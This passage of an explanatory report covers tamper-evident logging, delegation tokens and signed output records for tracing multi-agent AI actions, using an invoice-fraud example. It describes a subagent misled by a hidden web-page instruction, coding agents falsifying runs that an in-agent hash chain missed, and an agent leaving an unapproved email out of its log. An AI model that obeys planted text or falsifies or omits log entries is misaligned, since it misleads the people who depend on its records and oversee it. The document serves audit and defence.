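Here r_i is record i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0, which can be all zeros. Since h_3 covers record 3 and h_2, and h_2 covers record 2 and h_1, the last hash depends on every record in the log. A draft record format for AI agents links its entries this way.

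A week after the payment, the employee replaces the account number in record 3. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters (real ones usually have 64):

| Record | Hash stored when written | Hash computed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The manager's instruction | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. The request to the checking agent | a904 | a904 |
| 3. The subagent's look-up | 52bd | 0d97 |
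| 4. The payment | e6f0 | b31a |

Anyone who recomputes the chain sees that it stops matching at record 3. But the employee can recompute it too and overwrite 52bd and e6f0 with 0d97 and b31a, and the altered log then passes every check. Recomputing even a chain of several million entries doesn't take long.

The other attack is to delete the end of the log. An intruder who has redirected the payment deletes record 4 and its hash. Records 1 to 3 still form a valid chain ending in 52bd, so the log looks as if the payment has not been made yet.

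Both attacks fail against someone outside the firm who kept the value e6f0 and knows that it belonged to the fourth entry.

### Keys that the logging machine deletes

A machine cannot send its latest hash to anyone while it is offline. In the late 1990s, Bellare and Yee (2001, first version 1998) and Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, independently worked out how a secret key could protect old entries until the machine reconnects. Schneier and Kelsey's examples include an electronic wallet that connects to a bank's computer only occasionally.

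Both schemes rely on a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the right key can compute or check. In Schneier and Kelsey's version, the logging machine starts with a random key, K_1, and sends a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it computes the chain hash, then uses the current key to compute a tag on that hash. It then hashes the key to make the next one, K_2 = H(K_1), and permanently erases the old key.

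If an intruder takes over just after the machine has finished with record 3, the only key left on it is K_4. The intruder cannot reverse the hash to recover K_3, so they cannot make a valid tag for an altered record 3. Cryptographers call this forward security. The trusted machine still has K_1, from which it can derive every later key and check every tag.

An intruder who holds K_4 can still give every later false entry a valid tag without touching the old entries, and Schneier and Kelsey name this as the main limitation of their work. If a break-in left no entry, nobody can be certain that the machine was still uncompromised at any given time. The intruder could also log a fictitious attack hours after the real one. An intruder who arrives after the machine writes record 3 but before it replaces the key can still change that record.

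*A New Approach to Secure Logging*, by Ma and Tsudik, describes two further attacks. One is deleting entries from the end of the log, which the keys do not prevent while the log is still open. Schneier and Kelsey's design writes a closing entry when a log is complete, and an intruder cannot forge that entry at an earlier point. But until the log closes, the trusted machine does not know how many entries to expect, so it cannot tell a log cut off after record 2 from one that has no later entries yet.

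The other attack exploits a shortcut in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. They let a semi-trusted reader, such as an inspector, send the trusted machine just the last chain hash and its tag, reasoning that a correct tag there covers all earlier entries. But the intruder holding K_4 can alter record 3, recompute the chain and tag record 4 with the genuine key. The last tag is then correct, so the trusted machine approves the false log for the inspector. The tag on record 3 is wrong, but nobody finds out until the trusted machine receives the log and checks every tag.

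Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to merge each new tag into a single running tag and erase the separate ones. To cut the log back to record 2, an intruder would need the running tag as it stood at record 2, which no longer exists. However, checking one entry then requires checking all of them. Keeping the separate tags as well avoids this, but it takes a more elaborate scheme to stop an intruder from combining them into a running tag for a shorter log.

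These schemes suit a firm that wants to protect its own logs from intruders, or from an agent that gets control of the machine it runs on. They are little use against the firm itself, which can keep a copy of K_1 instead of erasing it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates the ability to write a log from the ability to check it, so outsiders can check the log, but the firm still writes it. Kelsey made the general point that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" in an email that Travis H. passed on to a mailing list (*Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006).

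One extension in Schneier and Kelsey's paper suits chains of agents better than the main scheme. Two machines exchange their latest chain hashes, and each writes the other's into its own log. If the paying agent and the checking agent did this at every hand-over, the checking firm could not rewrite anything from before the hand-over without contradicting the company's log. The machine that receives the first message also compares the sender's timestamp with its own clock, and logs an error if they disagree. The exchange takes two short messages and needs no outside party.

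### Publishing the hash

Storing a hash where the record's keeper cannot change it goes back to Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They wanted to prove when a document existed, for example in a dispute over an invention, without trusting the service that stamped it. A client sends the service only the document's hash, which keeps the contents private. The service includes data from the previous certificate in each new one and tells each client who came next. A challenger who doubts a certificate can ask the neighbouring clients for theirs, and then ask those clients' neighbours. The service can cheat only by building a false chain longer than the challenger is willing to check.

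Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) proposed in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* that a daily hash be printed in newspaper advertisements, because libraries keep newspapers on microfilm in many places and nobody can alter all the copies. The company Surety has used the scheme since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the hash then appearing in the New York Times.

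Haber and Stornetta also suggested that a company record the hashes of all the documents it creates each day in one log and time-stamp the log that evening. Nobody at the checking firm knows on the day of the payment that record 3 will matter, and by the time the employee has a motive to change it, the hash is already public.

The protection begins only when the hash leaves the firm. If the firm time-stamps its records each evening, an employee who notices an error that afternoon has several hours to rewrite the record. A time-stamp also shows only that nobody has back-dated a document, so a false record written today still gets a genuine stamp.

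### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check selectively. To prove that record 3 lies beneath a published hash, the firm has to supply everything that came after it in the log. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Each record gives a leaf, and each pair of neighbours gives a node above them:

leaf: L_i = H(0 ‖ r_i)

node: N = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right)

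With four records, L_1 and L_2 combine into N_12, L_3 and L_4 combine into N_34, and those two combine into the root, R_4, a single hash that depends on all four records. Without the 0 or 1 at the front of each hash input, someone could join L_3 and L_4 end to end and present the result as a record, because its hash would equal N_34.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the checking firm sends record 3, L_4 and N_12 to the company. The company hashes the record to get L_3, combines that with L_4 to get N_34, and combines N_12 with N_34. If the result equals the root the company already holds, the log contained this exact record when the firm computed that root. Passing off an edited record would require finding other data with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do for a sound hash function. The company also learns nothing about the contents of the other entries, which is useful if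 they concern other customers.

An inclusion proof contains a list of hashes that *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), the first draft of the web standard, calls an audit path. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the list. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the list has 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Crosby and Wallach applied such trees to logging in 2009, assuming that the log's keeper is completely untrusted. For a log of 80 million entries, their program's proof that an entry was present took about 3,100 bytes, which included more than the bare path. A hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes. The program handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, and 10,500 if other hardware did the signing.

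The firm also needs a way to show that the log has only grown. Suppose the company kept the root from when the log had three entries, R_3 = H(1 ‖ N_12 ‖ L_3), and the firm now presents R_4. The firm sends N_12, L_3 and L_4. The company recomputes R_3 from the first two and R_4 from all three. If the results match the root it kept and the root the firm presented, the first three records are the same in both versions. This is a consistency proof, and it is about as short as an inclusion proof.

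If the employee had altered record 3 in between, no set of hashes would produce both roots. An edit made a week late contradicts every root the firm has signed since it wrote the record. An auditor needs only one of those roots to detect the edit, but someone must have kept it. Where checking every root takes too much work, Crosby and Wallach suggest checking a random selection, so that the log's keeper cannot predict which roots will go unchecked.

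Their design also lets each node carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment. An auditor who asks for every payment above €1,000 can then check that the keeper has left none out, because every branch missing from the answer must show a maximum of €1,000 or less. In the same way, a keeper can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. The operator of the US order-tracking database, which may now delete data after three years, could offer regulators such a proof. The summaries are reliable only if clients label their entries correctly when they submit them.

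### The DigiNotar breach

A browser that connects to a bank's website must check that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank. Certificate authorities, firms that browser makers trust, vouch for this by signing a certificate that ties the key to the domain name. Any authority can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless authority can put any website at risk.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's domains. Someone used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 internet users, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July but did not tell the public, and the fraud came to light only in late August, after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that someone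 had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on the servers the intruder had taken over. Fox-IT could not rule out further fraudulent certificates that appeared in no surviving record. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September.

Engineers at Google began work on a remedy that year. The company launched its first log in March 2013, and in June Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) published the protocol as an experimental standard, *Certificate Transparency*. The protocol puts certificates in public logs so that anyone can check what the authorities have issued.

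A website now gets a certificate in these steps:

1. The website's owner applies to a certificate authority.
2. The authority prepares a preliminary certificate, with a marker that makes browsers reject it, and sends it to several logs.
3. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree within 24 hours.
4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and gives it to the owner.
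5. A visitor's browser checks the timestamps before it accepts the certificate.

### Logs, monitors and witnesses

Google, Cloudflare, the certificate authority Let's Encrypt and others run the logs and sign each new root. Monitors download the entries. Some check that the tree is consistent, and others search for particular domain names. A bank, for example, can run its own monitor or pay for a service that emails it whenever an authority issues a certificate for its domain.

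The bank can recognize a fraudulent certificate in the log because it knows which certificates it ordered. The log's operator cannot tell a fraudulent certificate from a real one and doesn't need to. A small website whose owner never checks the logs therefore gets much less protection, although a researcher reading them may spot a problem.

A witness stores the latest root of a log, requires a consistency proof before accepting a newer one, and then adds its own signature. It does not read the entries, so it needs very little computing power or storage, but it cannot detect a forged certificate.

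Witnesses guard against a log operator showing different histories to different people. In the invoice example, the checking firm could keep two trees, showing the company one with the wrong account number, which the company already knows about, and showing the firm's insurer one with the right number. Inclusion and consistency proofs would verify for both trees. The only evidence would be two different roots for the same number of entries, and the company and the insurer would each see just one.

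If the company and the insurer compare roots, they have the firm's signature on two contradictory statements, which is very strong evidence against it. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass every signed root to auditors immediately, a practice known as gossip. Witnesses compare roots before readers accept them. If there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures on a root, two conflicting roots need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. If readers required only three, one dishonest witness could be enough to get both roots accepted.

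For ordinary certificates, browsers require promises of inclusion from two or three logs, depending on how long the certificate lasts, but not signatures from witnesses. Chrome also requires the logs to have at least two different operators. An attacker would therefore need help from more than one operator, which is a reasonable substitute for witnesses when the operators are competitors.

### Logs that browsers stopped trusting

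No browser maker is publicly known to have dropped a log for deliberately showing two histories. Known removals had other causes. In November 2016, Google's Aviator log took longer than the promised 24 hours to add some certificates, and Google's Chrome team stopped accepting new entries from it. In May 2020, DigiCert, a certificate authority, reported that attackers had exploited a flaw in its server management software and might have obtained the signing key of one of its logs. Browsers stopped trusting new promises from that log.

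In 2021 a single bit flipped in another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022, and its entries no longer produced the signed root. The likely cause was a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. A monitor detected the mismatch, but DigiCert could not repair the log because any correction would have contradicted the signed root. DigiCert closed the log to new certificates.

The Yeti case suggests that the mathematics works, because an outsider found one wrong bit among tens of millions of entries. It also shows why an organisation should not rely on one log. Browsers could drop Yeti without breaking websites because each certificate also carried a promise from another log. If the same accident happened to a firm with a single append-only log of its agents' actions, the log would fail its own checks and the firm would have to persuade a court that the cause was innocent.

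### Refusing what has no proof

A Merkle tree cannot reveal certificates that nobody submitted to the log, so Certificate Transparency makes those certificates useless. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, intends for browsers to refuse any certificate that is not in a log, "effectively forcing" certificate authorities to submit every certificate they issue. The industry has not adopted that version, but browsers enforce a similar rule under the first.

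Chrome phased in the rule, starting in 2015 with certificates that involve extended identity checks. After Symantec, then a large authority, was found to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, Chrome required logging for all of Symantec's new certificates from June 2016. The requirement has covered every authority's new certificates since April 2018. Apple's Safari has a similar rule, and Firefox added one on desktop computers in February 2025. The burden on websites is small, since a signature can be as short as 64 bytes, according to a later IETF draft.

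Most visitors' browsers now reject a certificate if the authority that issued it skipped the logs. This is a stronger incentive than the fines for missing bank messages, because the rejection is immediate and doesn't depend on anyone discovering the omission.

Under Certificate Transparency, a browser accepts a log's promise to add a certificate, and a log that breaks the promise is caught only if somebody later asks for the inclusion proof. Programs other than browsers may not check for logging at all. Logging also doesn't stop a fraudulent certificate from working. The DigiNotar intruder could have logged the Google certificate, collected the promises and used it until Google noticed and got it revoked. But Google would not have had to wait weeks for a user in Iran to report a warning.

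### When agents could face the same rule

Software for recording agents' actions already uses hash chains and Merkle trees. Browsers' refusal to accept certificates without evidence of logging is harder to copy, because it depends on an independent party having to accept something before it takes effect.

A company could instruct its bank to reject any payment order from its agents that does not carry a log's signed promise to record it. An intruder with the paying agent's credentials would then have to submit a fraudulent payment to the log before the bank would accept it, and the company could watch the log for payments nobody had ordered. Software releases and changes to customer accounts could work the same way if the system receiving them belongs to someone other than the agent's operator, or at least to a separate department.

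Many agent actions have no such gatekeeper. Nobody has to approve a command that an agent runs on its own machine, and an ordinary website has no reason to ask visitors for proof of logging. At OpenAI, the package store accepted the agents' messages because it accepted files in general. Requiring proof of logging at the point of entry to Hugging Face's systems would not have stopped agents already running code on its servers.

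The invoice case falls in between. The paying agent could refuse any answer from the checking firm that came without proof that record 3 was in a log. The firm would then have a commercial reason to log, since nobody would pay for an unlogged answer. But its entry could give the account number and leave out the subagent. The paying agent can check that an entry exists for the answer it received, but cannot tell how many steps produced that answer. Forcing those steps into the log would require a component inside the checking firm that rejects every unlogged hand-over, and the firm would control that component.

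Privacy is the other obstacle. Website certificates are public, but the company will not want competitors to read its invoices. The log could hold only a hash of each record combined with a random number. Without the random number, an outsider who suspected a €4,800 payment to a particular account could hash that guess and look for a match. The company would need some way to find its own entries, perhaps a code for the originating principal like the customer codes in the US order-tracking database. It would also lose the help of outsiders, who can read every certificate in the public logs but could not interpret a list of hashes. This seems an acceptable tradeoff for commercial records, though the company would have to do more of the checking itself.

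### Whether the record was true

None of these constructions proves that a record was true when it was written. Dai and colleagues falsified logs whose hash chain verified, and a Merkle tree over the same logs would have verified too.

Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because its log holds the certificate's own data, which the browser also relies on, so there is no separate event for an entry to misreport. Records 1 and 4 of the invoice example could come close to this if the log held the manager's signed instruction and the signed payment order themselves, instead of an agent's account of them, because the company and the bank would have acted on those same documents. Record 3 is different because the look-up took place on somebody else's website. If the subagent wrote "found on the supplier's site" without visiting the site, the tree would preserve that false statement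 unchanged.

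## Tracing an output through several agents to the person who authorised it

A public log can show that a firm released an answer and has not changed it since, but it does not connect the wrong account number in the invoice example to the finance manager, who gave her order three hand-overs earlier. The credential that a program presents with a request can identify the person behind it, and most businesses already hold records of this kind.

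### What a credential records

Many online services control access with OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. A login server (an "authorization server" in OAuth) gives the program an access token, a piece of data that the program sends with each request.

A service that receives a user's token sometimes has to call another service for that user. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020) defines how it can trade the token for a new one. Under impersonation, the new token names only the user, so the next service cannot tell the program from the person. This is one way record 4 could come to show the manager making the payment herself. Under delegation, the token names both the user and the program acting for her. The login server's policy decides which kind it issues, but a program that submits only the user's token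 can get only an impersonation token.

Delegation can continue through several programs. Suppose the subagent needs a token to search a paid directory of business bank accounts. If every exchange on the way used delegation, the token would contain roughly this (the names are invented, and real tokens also carry times):

```
{
  "iss": "checking firm's login server",
  "aud": "account directory",
  "sub": "finance manager",
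  "act": {
    "sub": "subagent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "checking agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "paying agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. The top-level "sub" is the person on whose behalf the programs are acting. Each "act" (for actor) identifies a program, with the current one outermost and the earliest one deepest. If the directory logs this token with the search, that single entry is enough to trace the search to the manager. A related field, "may_act", can be included in the manager's own token to identify in advance the agent that may act for her.

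### What the token leaves open

Under the IETF's text, the directory considers only the manager and the subagent when it decides whether to allow the search. The nested actors, the agents in between, are "informational only". Access doesn't depend on that part of the list being right, so an error in it could easily go unnoticed.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard also has no common rules for building, extending or checking the list from one exchange to the next. The directory has to trust whichever server issued the last token. McGuinness (2026) warns in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* that a compromised or dishonest server can falsely claim that an agent took part when that agent never authorised anything. For example, the checking firm's server could list the company's paying agent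 in a token for a search that the company never asked for.

A companion draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts*, adds signed evidence of the earlier steps, so the directory need not rely on the last server to have passed on the list faithfully. The server that adds an agent signs the evidence for that step. Under McGuinness's proposal, the agents sign too. Each agent signs a statement that it took part and names the service for which it authorised the new token, and the token carries these statements in a hash chain. Prasad and colleagues have agents sign similar statements, but the login server keeps them and the token carries only a running hash. This keeps the tokens smaller, but anyone who later wants to check the agents' signatures depends on the server having kept them. Neither proposal is an approved standard. McGuinness also acknowledges that his does not protect a service that still accepts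 tokens without the signed statements, because a dishonest server would leave them out.

Prasad and colleagues let the server hide some or all of the earlier agents. This is useful because the directory does not need to know who the checking firm's customers are. An investigator starting from the directory's log would then need the server's help to identify the hidden agents, much as a regulator needs a broker's help to identify the customer behind a code.

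Even a fully signed token is issued before the work begins. It shows that the subagent had permission to search the directory, but none of its fields cover the account number, which came later. Nian and colleagues also distinguish who had permission to act from who caused an outcome, and consider the second question largely open for chains of agents.

### Signing what an agent releases

In August 2026 two independent researchers in Seattle, Lifei Liu and Haoran Yu, proposed a way to record the output as well, in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. They identify two gaps in credentials. The first, which they call output binding, is the gap just described, that a credential does not attest to the bytes an agent later releases. The second is edge consent, where an "edge" is a hand-over between agents. If only the receiving firm signs the record of a hand-over,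 the record does not prove that the sender agreed to it, so anyone who steals the receiving firm's key can name any sender.

The operator's runtime, the software that runs the agent and delivers its answers, closes the output gap by signing each answer before delivering it. The runtime hashes the answer and puts the hash into a record with the operator's name, the agent's identifier, the creation and expiry times, a link to the preceding record and a single-use random number. It signs the whole record with the operator's key. The recipient hashes the bytes it received, compares the result with the hash in the record, and checks the signature against a list of approved operators' public keys.

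In Liu and Yu's design, the agent neither holds the signing key nor fills in any of the signed fields, because anyone who can influence what a language model reads may also influence what it signs. A web page with hidden instructions could lead it to sign a false record. In a rival design, *AIP* (2026), the agent itself signs an optional hash of the final result. However, AIP has the advantage that an agent can narrow its permissions before passing them to a subagent, without contacting a central server.

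If the runtime signs the answer, the company has to trust whoever operates the runtime. The signature protects the company against a misled agent and against anyone who alters the answer in transit, but not against a checking firm that changes its own software to sign something false. Even then, the signature would commit the firm to that answer.

### Three ways to link the hand-overs

Signed outputs still have to be linked. If each record carried only its own signature, someone could remove the checking agent's record from the middle of the path and every remaining record would still verify. Liu and Yu compare three structures that prevent this.

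A signed linked list is a hash chain in which the operator that issues each record signs it together with the hash of the previous record.

The Merkle-chain variant replaces that single hash with a Merkle root over the whole path so far. This would let a verifier check one chosen ancestor without reading everything. Liu and Yu's verifier always reads the whole path, so in their case the variant adds overhead but no protection.

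The third structure, which they call a signed DAG (a directed acyclic graph, meaning that the links never loop back), requires two signatures whenever work passes between operators. Both operators sign the same text:

t = (label, H(parent record), child record without its signatures)

The label ties the signature to one purpose, so nobody can reuse the signature in another protocol. The text contains every field of the child's record, including the hash of the child's output. The child's operator then adds the signatures and signs the completed record. A hand-over between two agents of the same operator needs only that operator's signature.

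| | Signed linked list | Merkle chain | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a valid path proves about a hand-over between firms | The receiver named this sender | The receiver named this sender | Sender and receiver both agreed to it |
| Someone without a key alters, removes or moves a record | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| A thief with the receiver's key names a false sender | Misses | Misses | Detects |
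| A thief with one operator's key rewrites that operator's latest records | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| A thief with both operators' keys invents a hand-over | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Average time to check the links | 24.3 microseconds | 72.7 microseconds | 499.2 microseconds |
| The sender's signing service must be online | No | No | Yes |

The table's third row shows why the co-signed graph is preferable. Liu and Yu prove that, as long as nobody can forge the sender's signature, someone who steals only the receiver's key has a negligible chance of adding a false hand-over. With the other two structures the thief always succeeds, because computing the link to a sender's record requires no secret.

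The researchers also ran 27,000 altered paths through their software, and it rejected all of them. They wrote the alterations themselves, so they rightly claim only that the software applies its own rules correctly.

The timings come from a laptop and paths five levels deep. The paper's summary gives them per hop, while its results section seems to give them for the whole path. Even if they are per hop, checking five co-signed links takes about 2.5 milliseconds. In a more realistic test, one agent found another, the second agent called a tool, and a small language model wrote the answer. Over 30 tasks each, the average was 771 milliseconds with no records, 826 with the linked list and 813 with the co-signed graph. The co-signed graph does more work than the linked list, so its lower average must be noise, and the overhead it seems to add is about as uncertain. The researchers also timed issuing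 and checking the records separately, and the two together took 28 milliseconds.

A third test, on three Amazon servers in separate data centres, took under 9 milliseconds to issue and check each path. It left out encrypted connections and a protected store for the keys, which operators would want in a real deployment. No test involved two separate companies.

The larger drawback is that the sender's signing service has to respond to every hand-over, and if it refuses or takes too long, the hand-over does not go ahead. Liu and Yu recommend the linked list where a single operator runs all the agents, and the co-signed graph for hand-overs between operators that can tolerate the wait.

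### The invoice in co-signed records

In Liu and Yu's own tests, each agent released a single output. The checking agent in the invoice example releases two messages, an instruction to the subagent and an answer to the paying agent, so it is simplest to give each message its own record:

| Record | Message it covers | Preceding record | Who signs | Stated depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The paying agent's request to the checking agent | None | Company | 1 |
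| B | The checking agent's instruction to the subagent | A | Company and checking firm | 2 |
| C | The subagent's answer, with the wrong account number | B | Checking firm | 3 |
| D | The checking agent's answer to the paying agent | C | Checking firm | 4 |

The checking firm's runtime drafts record B and sends it to the company's signing service. The service finds request A among the company's records and signs the draft. The firm signs the same text, puts both signatures into B and seals it. Neither side can now deny that the company's request led to the firm's work. The subagent then runs its search, and the answer reaches the paying agent with record D attached.

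When the loss is discovered, the company has A and D and asks the firm for B and C. If the employee has since corrected the account number in C, C's hash no longer matches the one in D. If the firm withholds C, the company has only three records, but the depth recorded in D is four, so the path fails. Once the company has received D, the firm is committed to the version of C that existed when its runtime wrote D.

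But the firm could have left the subagent out. Each record links only to earlier ones, so nothing in A or B lists what came after. If the firm had linked D straight to A, the company would have signed that hand-over, since request A was genuine, and the two-record path would have passed verification. *SARC* requires the delegating agent's trace to include the subagent's full identification, because a summary loses the difference between decisions the agent delegated and those it made itself. A contract could impose that rule on the checking firm, but these records would not reveal a breach.

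The manager is also missing, because only operators sign in this scheme and the path ends at the company's software. To trace the output to her, the company has to attach her instruction to record A or keep the token that names her. The two techniques complement each other, since the token identifies the person and the signed outputs record what the agents produced.

In the realistic test, the receiving agent had one record, and the sender signed it only after the model had written its answer. A signature that late shows that the sender accepts the hand-over, but not that it ordered the work beforehand. The sender would also be signing for the hash of an answer it hadn't checked, and the other side's lawyers might later present the signature as approval. If each message has its own record, the company signs before the search begins.

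### A partner that keeps no records

If the checking firm passes the look-up to a freelancer's agent that has no signing key and stores nothing, the hand-over fails under the co-signed structure. This is the right result if the firm can choose another partner. If the firm goes ahead without a record, the trail ends at the firm.

Prasad and colleagues describe a lighter requirement, a signed acknowledgement in which the recipient accepts responsibility for a particular request. The recipient may not sign until it has either done the work or stored enough to recover the request later, so an acknowledgement guarantees a minimum of record-keeping. It does not prove that the recipient did the work, or did it well. A caller can treat a request without an acknowledgement as never accepted and send it to another recipient.

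Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service an agent calls, such as the account directory, sign a receipt of what it observed. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The receipt contains hashes of the request and the response, the outcome and the time. An operator that falsifies its own logs cannot forge these receipts, because it doesn't hold the service's key. But Figuera concedes that services have no reason to issue receipts today, and an agent that avoids the participating services leaves none.

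Contracts can cover much of this gap. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that liability follow the chain of agreements. The company claims its loss from the checking firm, which cannot excuse itself by blaming the freelancer but can claim from the freelancer in turn. The firm that chose the freelancer then bears the consequences of the missing records, and the company has to prove only one hand-over. This seems the most practical answer for ordinary business, though it helps little if the firm cannot pay or its contract excludes such claims.

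### A stolen signing key

An intruder who steals the checking firm's key could use the firm's systems to collect private account details and blame the company. With a linked list, the intruder only has to sign a record that names the company's request A as the source, and every check passes. The co-signed graph also requires the company's signature.

That only helps if the company's signing service checks each request against the hand-overs that the company's own agents have made, and refuses any that don't match. If it signs every request, the intruder can get a signature by asking for one, and the signature would prove as little as the sub-postmasters' declarations did under Horizon. Liu and Yu confirmed that a refusal stops the hand-over, but they leave the rules for refusing to each operator.

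The intruder can still replace the firm's own records, C and D, under any of the three structures. The company's copy of the original D would contradict the new one, which exposes the problem. But both versions carry a valid signature, so the signatures alone don't show which one is genuine.

Cancelling a stolen key would presumably also invalidate genuine records from before the theft, which investigators need, because Liu and Yu's verifier rejects any record signed with a cancelled key. Accepting records dated before the theft would not work either, because the intruder can write any date. Figuera instead uses the time at which the public log received a record, but Liu and Yu designed their scheme to work without a public log, so it has no such timestamp. Each verifier in their prototype also keeps its own list of cancelled keys and does not share additions with the others.

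### An agent misled by what it read

The subagent may have found a web page with a hidden instruction telling AI agents that the supplier had changed banks. By then the manager had given her order, the login servers had issued their tokens and both firms had signed the hand-over. The records would all be genuine, and they would lead from the fraudulent account to the manager, who never asked for that account to be used. Liu and Yu accept this as a limit of their design.

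Surapani and colleagues describe such an attack as a way to bypass authorisation, in which text from an outside source is treated as if it had the user's authority. They recommend keeping one map of who delegated authority to whom and a separate map of where each piece of information came from. Checking both before the payment would show that the manager's delegation covers paying this supplier, but that the account number came from an unverified web page. The system could then stop and ask her.

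Liu and Yu's records cover what agents release but not what they read. Adding a hash of each page the subagent opened to record C, and keeping a copy of each page, would let an investigator find the hidden instruction even after the attacker had taken it down. The investigator would still have to infer that this page, and not one of the others, led the model to its answer.

### A vague order

If the manager had told the paying agent to "deal with the outstanding invoices", the chain would still correctly lead to her, but it would not show whether she had authorised a payment of €4,800 to that account. Delegation tokens don't help much here. McGuinness deliberately leaves consent to particular actions out of his signed statements, which record only the service and resources that each new token is for.

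Payment protocols record authorisation more exactly. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol expresses a user's authorisation as signed mandates, tied by a hash to the contents of the transaction. *Provable Authority* itself proposes checking agents against the same company record that sets what each employee may approve. Before each payment, the system would check the amount against limits on single transactions and on the total, then issue a single-use credential.

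A mandate for "€4,800 to this account" would have shown the manager the account number before she signed. But requiring such a specific mandate for every payment would defeat the purpose of having a paying agent, and people who sign dozens of mandates a day stop reading them. A standing limit for known accounts, with a specific mandate for each new account, looks like a sensible compromise.

When an order has to stay vague, the company could log the manager's exact words and, separately, what the paying agent took them to mean. An investigator could then tell a bad order from a bad interpretation. If the agent logged only its own version, its interpretation would be attributed to the manager.

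### The source of an order and responsibility for the result

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that a full record of where each step came from makes responsibility "computable and actionable". It proposes a mathematical function for tracing causes and a table-like structure for distributing responsibility, which it applies to a real incident.

Records A to D can support opposite conclusions about who should bear the €4,800 loss, depending on the contract. If the checking firm's contract promises that every account it confirms belongs to the named supplier, the firm broke its promise and should bear the loss. If the contract instead describes the firm's answer as unverified information that the customer must confirm by phone, the company should bear the loss because it skipped the call. Any formula for responsibility therefore needs the parties' duties as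 an input.

Several agents can also cause a loss together, with no single chain of orders leading to it. Nian and colleagues suggest that investigators should then recover the part of the network that contributed, instead of one chain. They also propose a simpler measure, the share of actions for which the full chain can be recovered. A company could reasonably demand that figure from the checking firm before signing a contract, because it measures how well the firm's records trace actions without prejudging who is at fault.

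The request, the search, the wrong number and the payment would all trace back to the manager, although she decided only to pay a genuine invoice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* asks auditors to distinguish an agent that carried out its task badly from a person who gave a harmful instruction. The chain would lead to her in either case, so an auditor has to read her request to tell which happened.

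## Recorders kept outside the agent

The checking firm's own software writes and signs the records of its hand-overs, so the value of those records depends on where that software runs and who controls it. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the hash chain inside the coding agent's software missed all 28 falsified runs. According to Zhao, a second log kept outside that software flagged all of them.

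### What an agent's own log cannot settle

Zhao also proves that no check of the agent's own log can show that the log is complete. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. The agent may have sent two emails, both approved, or it may have sent those two and an unapproved third that it left out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so any checking rule must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". This holds even if the log is signed and hash-chained and copies of the hashes are kept elsewhere.

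One email that certainly went out and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it are enough to disprove the firm's claim that every email was approved. Supporting the claim requires evidence that would reveal any unapproved email, such as the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing message must pass through.

Approvals also need an independent record. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions had no matching approval. The chat log entry proves only that somebody confirmed something under the user's account.

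The proof holds only if independent writers record accurately what reaches them, and Zhao treats a gateway as independent if another team in the same firm runs it. That is good enough for the firm's own auditors, but the company disputing the €4,800 would reasonably treat both teams as one party.

### Five places for a recorder

| Where the recorder runs | What it can capture | What it misses | Who could alter its records |
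|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Tool calls, model calls and approvals | Anything the agent does through code that doesn't load the recorder | The agent, its add-ons, an intruder, the operator |
| In the software that launches the agent | The task, the sequence of steps, the subagents it starts | Agents that other software starts; hidden effects of a tool | An intruder who controls that software, the operator |
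| At a gateway for tool calls | Each call that passes through, with its arguments | Calls by another route; usually the reason for a call | The gateway's administrators, who normally work for the operator |
| At the service that receives the action | Requests that reached that service, and its replies | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The service |
| In hardware-protected memory | The same as an ordinary recorder in that position | The same as an ordinary recorder in that position | Nobody while the entry is in protected memory, unless the hardware has a flaw |

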